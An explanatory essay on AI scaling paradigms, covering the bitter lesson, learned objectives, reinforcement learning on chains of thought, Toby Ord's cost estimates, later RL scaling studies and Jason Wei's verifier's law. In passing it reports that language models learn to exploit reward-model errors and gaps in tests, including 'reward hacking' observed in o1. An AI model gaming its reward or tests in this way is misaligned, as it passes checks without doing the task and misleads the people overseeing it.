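Sutton doubts that language models follow his lesson. According to a paraphrase on the personal blog youngju.dev (2026), he accepts that their learning has scaled, but objects that they learn from human text, which is finite and second-hand, and create little new data by interacting with the world. On this view, they may be the largest attempt yet to build human knowledge into AI. In an interview summarised in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says language models represent about a quarter of intelligence.

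Language models do well by Chung's version of the lesson, because their developers do not write rules of grammar or chemistry into them, but worse by Sutton's, because the supply of human text does not grow as compute gets cheaper. Sutton's version is the better test of whether a method can keep scaling, and the shortage of good text for pretraining suggests that his concern is justified.

Some well-known researchers are now betting on other approaches, as the publication Transformer describes in *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at DeepMind, raised over $1 billion for a company that aims to train AI by trial and error without human data. This would take the bitter lesson further than language models do, and it resembles the third curve on Chung's graph. Yann LeCun's AMI Labs, which also raised over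 $1 billion, is working on models that predict abstract summaries of what they observe instead of individual words or pixels. Yuan Cao's Unreasonable Labs goes against the lesson more directly by combining language models with symbolic reasoning. OpenAI has hired Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the Transformer, to study new architectures. So far these are mostly bets rather than results, and the article finds little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working.

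### The learning objective as the bottleneck

When a student asked in spring 2024 which assumption the field should drop next, Chung named the learning objective. Pretraining and much fine-tuning use maximum likelihood, which means minimising the usual loss. For a prompt x with a recorded answer y, training maximises log p(y | x). The probabilities of all possible answers sum to 1, so raising one lowers the others. This works for an arithmetic problem with one right answer, but if the prompt is "write a poem", the objective treats the recorded poem as correct and every other poem as a mistake.

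This applies more to a single training example than to training as a whole. A large body of text continues similar sentences in many ways, and a model gets the lowest loss by dividing its probability among them, as with "drink" and "study" in Wei's Dartmouth example. The problem is worse in fine-tuning, where a prompt may have only one recorded answer. Maximum likelihood also trains a model to imitate a bad poem in its data as faithfully as a good one.

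Chung preferred a learned objective. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which ones they prefer. Training then maximises the average predicted reward r(x, y) over the language model's own answers y to prompts x. Many different poems can earn a high reward, so Chung considers this a much less structured objective. It still contains assumptions, because the reward model picks up the tastes and errors of the people who made the comparisons, and a language model can learn to exploit those errors. Chung thought RLHF was "not really that scalable", but he took it as proof that a learned objective could work.

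Chung made a related argument in a talk at MIT called "Don't teach. Incentivize." He favoured giving models incentives that lead them to acquire general skills, rather than teaching each skill directly. OpenAI changed the objective later that year with o1.

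## The second paradigm: reinforcement learning on chains of thought

### The same compute for every token

Chung objected to next-word prediction because it treats one recorded answer as the only right one. Wei's objection, in his slides on the two paradigms, is that a model uses about the same compute for every token. If it has to answer at once, it uses no more compute on a competition maths problem than on naming the capital of California.

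Wei asks his audience to pretend to be ChatGPT and start typing the moment they see this question: what is the square of ((8 − 2) × 3 + 4)³ / 8? The choices include 1,483,492, 1,395,394 and 1,771,561. Almost nobody can pick the right one at a glance, but the problem is easy in steps:

- (8 − 2) × 3 + 4 = 22
- 22³ = 10,648
- 10,648 / 8 = 1,331
- 1,331² = 1,771,561

A model that writes out these steps runs once for every token in them, and each run can use the results of earlier runs. Wei concedes that a single run might in principle contain enough compute for hard problems. In practice, he wants the model to use more or less compute depending on the problem, and to do so by writing text that resembles what it learned from.

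Chain-of-thought prompting, Wei's 2022 method of putting worked examples in the prompt, was an early way to do this without changing the model's parameters. 机器之心 recounts that it greatly improved multi-step reasoning, but only in models that were large enough. Wei came to think that prompting was not enough, because the training data contained few examples of the inner "stream of thought" he wanted, in which someone tries an approach, notices that it seems wrong and tries something else. Most reasoning on the internet is a finished solution, and people rarely publish the dead ends.

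### Learning from its own attempts

Reinforcement learning (RL) gets around this shortage because the model produces its own reasoning and a program only has to check the final answer. OpenAI has not published its method, but many open projects use variants of a method called GRPO. For each problem, the model writes a group of attempts, often 16. Suppose four are right and earn a reward of 1, while the other twelve earn 0. The average is 0.25, so each right attempt scores 0.75 above it and each wrong one 0.25 below. Training then makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. Nobody grades the individual steps, but training still reinforces a habit such as checking work if it leads to more right answers.

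When all 16 attempts fail, each attempt's score equals the average, so the model learns nothing from the problem. RL therefore needs a model that already succeeds some of the time, and pretraining provides one.

Wei makes the same point in a blog post about learning "on-policy", which means acting for oneself and learning from the reward instead of copying other people's successes. He considers imitation useful for raising the success rate above zero. After that, a model should learn from its own attempts, because its strengths differ from those of people. His example is that RL teaches models to solve maths word problems better than fine-tuning on human-written chains of thought does. (He also applies the lesson to his own career, having concluded that he would never surpass other researchers by imitating them.)

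### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

The main evidence for the second paradigm is a pair of graphs in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that introduced o1 on 12 September. Both show o1's accuracy on AIME, a 15-problem exam for the best high-school maths students in the United States. In one graph, accuracy rises with the compute used for RL. In the other, it rises with test-time compute, the amount the model uses when answering. Both compute axes are logarithmic, and OpenAI left the numbers off them, so outsiders can see the shape of the curves but not how much compute the improvement took.

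On the 2024 exams, GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier model, solved 12% of the problems on average. o1 solved 74% with one attempt per problem and 83% when it took the most common answer from 64 attempts. It reached 93% when a learned scoring function ranked 1,000 attempts. Extra attempts helped GPT-4o much less. In the post's appendix, which gives slightly different figures, taking the most common of 64 answers raised its score only from 9% to 13%.

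In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that the approach also worked outside OpenAI. It released the parameters of its reasoning model R1 and described how the model was trained. For a version called R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied RL directly to a pretrained model, without first showing it examples of long reasoning. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that this RL run took 100,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour), or 3.75% of the compute used in pretraining. The early gains from the second paradigm therefore required very little compute compared with pretraining.

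### Ord's estimate of the cost

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argues that the gains that take little compute are nearly over. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), he starts from o1's two graphs, judging that each covers about a 100-fold range of compute. Over that range, more test-time compute raises accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, while more RL raises it only from about 33% to 66%. Because the RL slope is half as steep and the compute axis is logarithmic, RL would need twice as many factors of ten, or 10,000 times the compute, to go from 20% to 80%. A later OpenAI graph for o1 and its successor o3 is roughly consistent with this, with accuracy rising from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold range.

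To bring in pretraining, Ord uses two earlier estimates that 100 times more training compute is worth about 1,000 times more test-time compute. Doubling the number of zeros again gives the figure for RL:

| Gain | Pretraining | Test-time compute | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 20% to 80% on AIME | not estimated | 100× | 10,000× |
| One GPT generation, such as GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 100× | 1,000× | 1,000,000× |

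Part of his explanation is that next-word prediction gives a model feedback on every token, while RL may give it only one reward after thousands of tokens. A commenter on the forum LessWrong replied that a constant disadvantage would move the curve sideways without making it flatter. For the slope to fall, the disadvantage has to grow during training. It could grow, for example, if chains of thought get longer as training continues. If their length grows in proportion to the number of training steps, 100 times the compute allows only ten times the steps.

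Ord also argues that RL helps mainly by making longer thinking useful. He compared Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 with the earlier model he assumes it was built on. Sonnet 3.7 scored 34 percentage points higher on one set of hard maths problems, and he attributes 6 of those points to better reasoning at the same length and 28 to chains of thought up to 30 times as long. A developer pays for training once but pays for long answers every time someone asks a question. RL training is also becoming expensive. xAI's launch chart for Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that RL had reached the same compute as pretraining. Once the two are equal, another tenfold increase in RL compute makes the whole training run 5.5 times as expensive.

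In the LessWrong discussion of *How well does RL scale?*, another commenter objected that RL raises the level at which longer thinking stops helping, so no amount of thinking would let the older model catch up. Ord agreed that RL makes more thinking useful, and by the end the two disagreed mostly about how much people would pay. Ord doubted that someone who pays about a dollar a day would ever pay a thousand, while the commenter expected people to pay far more once models could do longer and more valuable tasks.

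*How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, is a more damaging reply. It accepts that RL works largely through longer output, but points out that Ord read his slopes from a few dots on graphs without numbers. Better algorithms can also make the RL curve much steeper, and the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by very roughly five to ten times a year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, one OpenAI model needed about 43 million output tokens to reach 27% in April 2025. By December a newer one needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI adds that such figures may overstate the abilities of small models, which tend to do better on benchmarks than in general use.

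Ord is probably right that a tenfold increase in RL compute improved performance less than a tenfold increase in either of the other two kinds did, at least with the methods of 2024 and 2025. The figure of 1,000,000 is much less reliable, since it comes from multiplying several rough estimates and depends heavily on one maths exam.

### What later studies measured

Khatri and colleagues ran the kind of study that pretraining had in 2020. Using more than 400,000 GPU-hours, they trained models on maths problems with many variants of RL and fitted the results with an S-shaped curve:

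R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed on problems held back from training, and C is the RL compute. R starts at R₀ and approaches a ceiling A. It has made half its total gain when C equals C_mid, and B sets how steeply it rises. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run with an 8-billion-parameter model, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000.

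This satisfies Wei's definition of scaling, because a developer can tell partway through a run whether it is worth continuing. But the prediction covers only a doubling of compute, whereas Wei cites a factor of ten million for pretraining. Another difference is the ceiling, which was fitted at only 61% accuracy for the best recipe for the 8-billion-parameter model. Some levelling off is inevitable because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, but this ceiling is far below that limit.

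Developers can raise the ceiling. In one comparison, computing the model's last layer more precisely raised it from 52% to 61%. A larger model beat the smaller one's score with a sixth of the RL compute. When Khatri and colleagues let the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000, it learned more slowly at first but ended up higher. They connect such reversals to the bitter lesson. These are clearer examples of crossing curves than Chung found in the Transformer, although most of the methods differ in their training settings rather than in how much human knowledge they contain.

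Gains from training on one subject may not carry over to others. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two open models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both improved at maths, but on many other tasks one got better while the other got worse. Curves fitted to the first part of Qwen's training predicted its maths scores well at nearly twice the compute, but were less reliable for coding and planning. This matters because Wei's economic argument justifies extreme spending only when the measure of capability is very general, and success on maths problems is a less general measure than loss on a huge variety of text.

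Cheng and colleagues also looked at whether RL teaches new ways of reasoning or makes existing ones more frequent. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the original models often solved more maths problems than the trained ones, which suggests that RL had narrowed the range of approaches. But on a planning task where Qwen rarely succeeded, training raised the share of problems it solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. About 13% of the trained model's answers used an approach absent from 16 samples of the original model's answers, but 16 samples are too few to show that these approaches were new.

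The two paradigms also depend on each other. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) used chess because it let them vary both stages with little compute. They pretrained small models on human games, then trained them with RL on puzzles. Models with more pretraining gained more from each tenfold increase in RL, and the same pattern appeared in a 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematical text. As the total budget grew, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% for one model size. On hard puzzles, RL also led the model to produce correct moves that it had almost never produced before. These results fit well with Wei's claim that the first paradigm is still under way.

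Meta's lab, where Wei then worked, reported similar progress in a large commercial model. In Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), accuracy on the training problems rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of RL steps, and accuracy on unseen problems also improves smoothly. Meta penalised long thinking, and on tests such as AIME the model first lengthened its reasoning, then compressed it sharply, and then lengthened it again to reach higher scores. This weakens Ord's case a little, though Meta plotted accuracy against training steps instead of compute, so its graph does not show how much compute the gains required.

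The boundary between the paradigms is also less sharp than Wei's slides suggest. In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), Dong and colleagues at Microsoft Research had a model reason before predicting the next token of ordinary text and rewarded correct predictions. Any text can serve as training data, as in pretraining, but the model has to write a chain of thought for every prediction.

### Verifier's law

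RL needs a way to tell good attempts from bad ones. Wei's slides mention crosswords and sudoku, which take much longer to solve than to check. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei generalizes this, claiming that the easier it is to check solutions to a task, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He calls the relationship "proportional" and breaks verifiability into five conditions. One of his examples, finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length 1, meets all five. Another is the claim that people should eat only bison and broccoli, which is easy to make but would take years to check. The rest of the table's last column follows from what a trial of such a diet would involve.

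| Condition | Hexagon problem | Diet |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth: everyone agrees what a good solution is | Yes, smaller is better | Partly, since people value different benefits |
| Fast to verify | Seconds | Years |
| Scalable: many solutions can be checked at once | Yes | Each diet needs its own volunteers |
| Low noise | Yes | No, much else affects health |
| Continuous reward: solutions can be ranked | Yes, by size | Partly |

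AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and improves the best ones, has worked on the hexagon problem. Wei expects AI to solve every solvable problem of this kind within a few years.

His main evidence is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that AI has so far solved them. But as he notes himself, a benchmark that failed the first four conditions would struggle to become popular. There are therefore few hard-to-check benchmarks to compare with, and the word "proportional" has no measurement behind it. The law is better read as a rule of thumb about where RL will work first. (Another version of the post calls it "verifier's rule".)

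Many important tasks are hard to check, such as giving good advice or choosing which research question to pursue. Wei accepts that AI will have a "jagged edge" and be much better at verifiable tasks. o1 already showed signs of this. OpenAI reported that human raters strongly preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o for data analysis, coding and maths, but not for some writing and other language tasks.

Wei argues that people can make a task easier to check by doing some work beforehand, such as writing an answer key for a maths contest or a good set of test cases for a program. But the check may cover only part of what people want. A program can pass every test and still be badly written, and a model under strong training will exploit whatever the tests miss. OpenAI observed some of this "reward hacking" in o1.

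### From seconds to months

In his slides, Wei imagines an AI that thinks for seconds, then minutes, hours, days, weeks and months. In his example, a user asks for the best way to make AI safe, along with a paper and working code. The model reads the existing literature, runs new experiments and returns a body of work.

OpenAI had similar hopes. LifeArchitect.ai's *o1* (2024) quotes OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who said when o1 was released that it thought for seconds and that the company wanted later versions to think for hours, days or even weeks. A model can also use more compute on an answer without taking longer. Meta had several Muse Spark agents work on hard problems in parallel, and they did better than a single agent in about the same time.

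Long runs still matter because harder tasks often take more steps, as Epoch AI notes in its reply to Ord. These runs are expensive at first, but the price may fall quickly. In Epoch AI's hypothetical example, a software job that first costs $50,000 to do with AI would cost $500 two years later if costs keep falling at the fastest rate it considers.

Making AI safe is a hard task to train for under Wei's conditions. Testing an idea on AI models often requires a training run, which takes longer than a few seconds. Experts also disagree on what would count as success, so RL has no clear reward.

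Wei's latest move, to Mercor, suggests that he also sees checking as a bottleneck. When he joined, he said that data will shape the next frontier as more companies train their own models, 机器之心 reported. Mercor tests models on real professional work and has experts explain the failures. In one experiment, it raised an open model's score on a benchmark of professional tasks from 16% to 27%. Wei now has a commercial interest in this view, but the view follows from verifier's law, since RL can only spread to law or finance if someone works out how to grade the answers. That work depends on human experts, whose time does not get cheaper as compute does.
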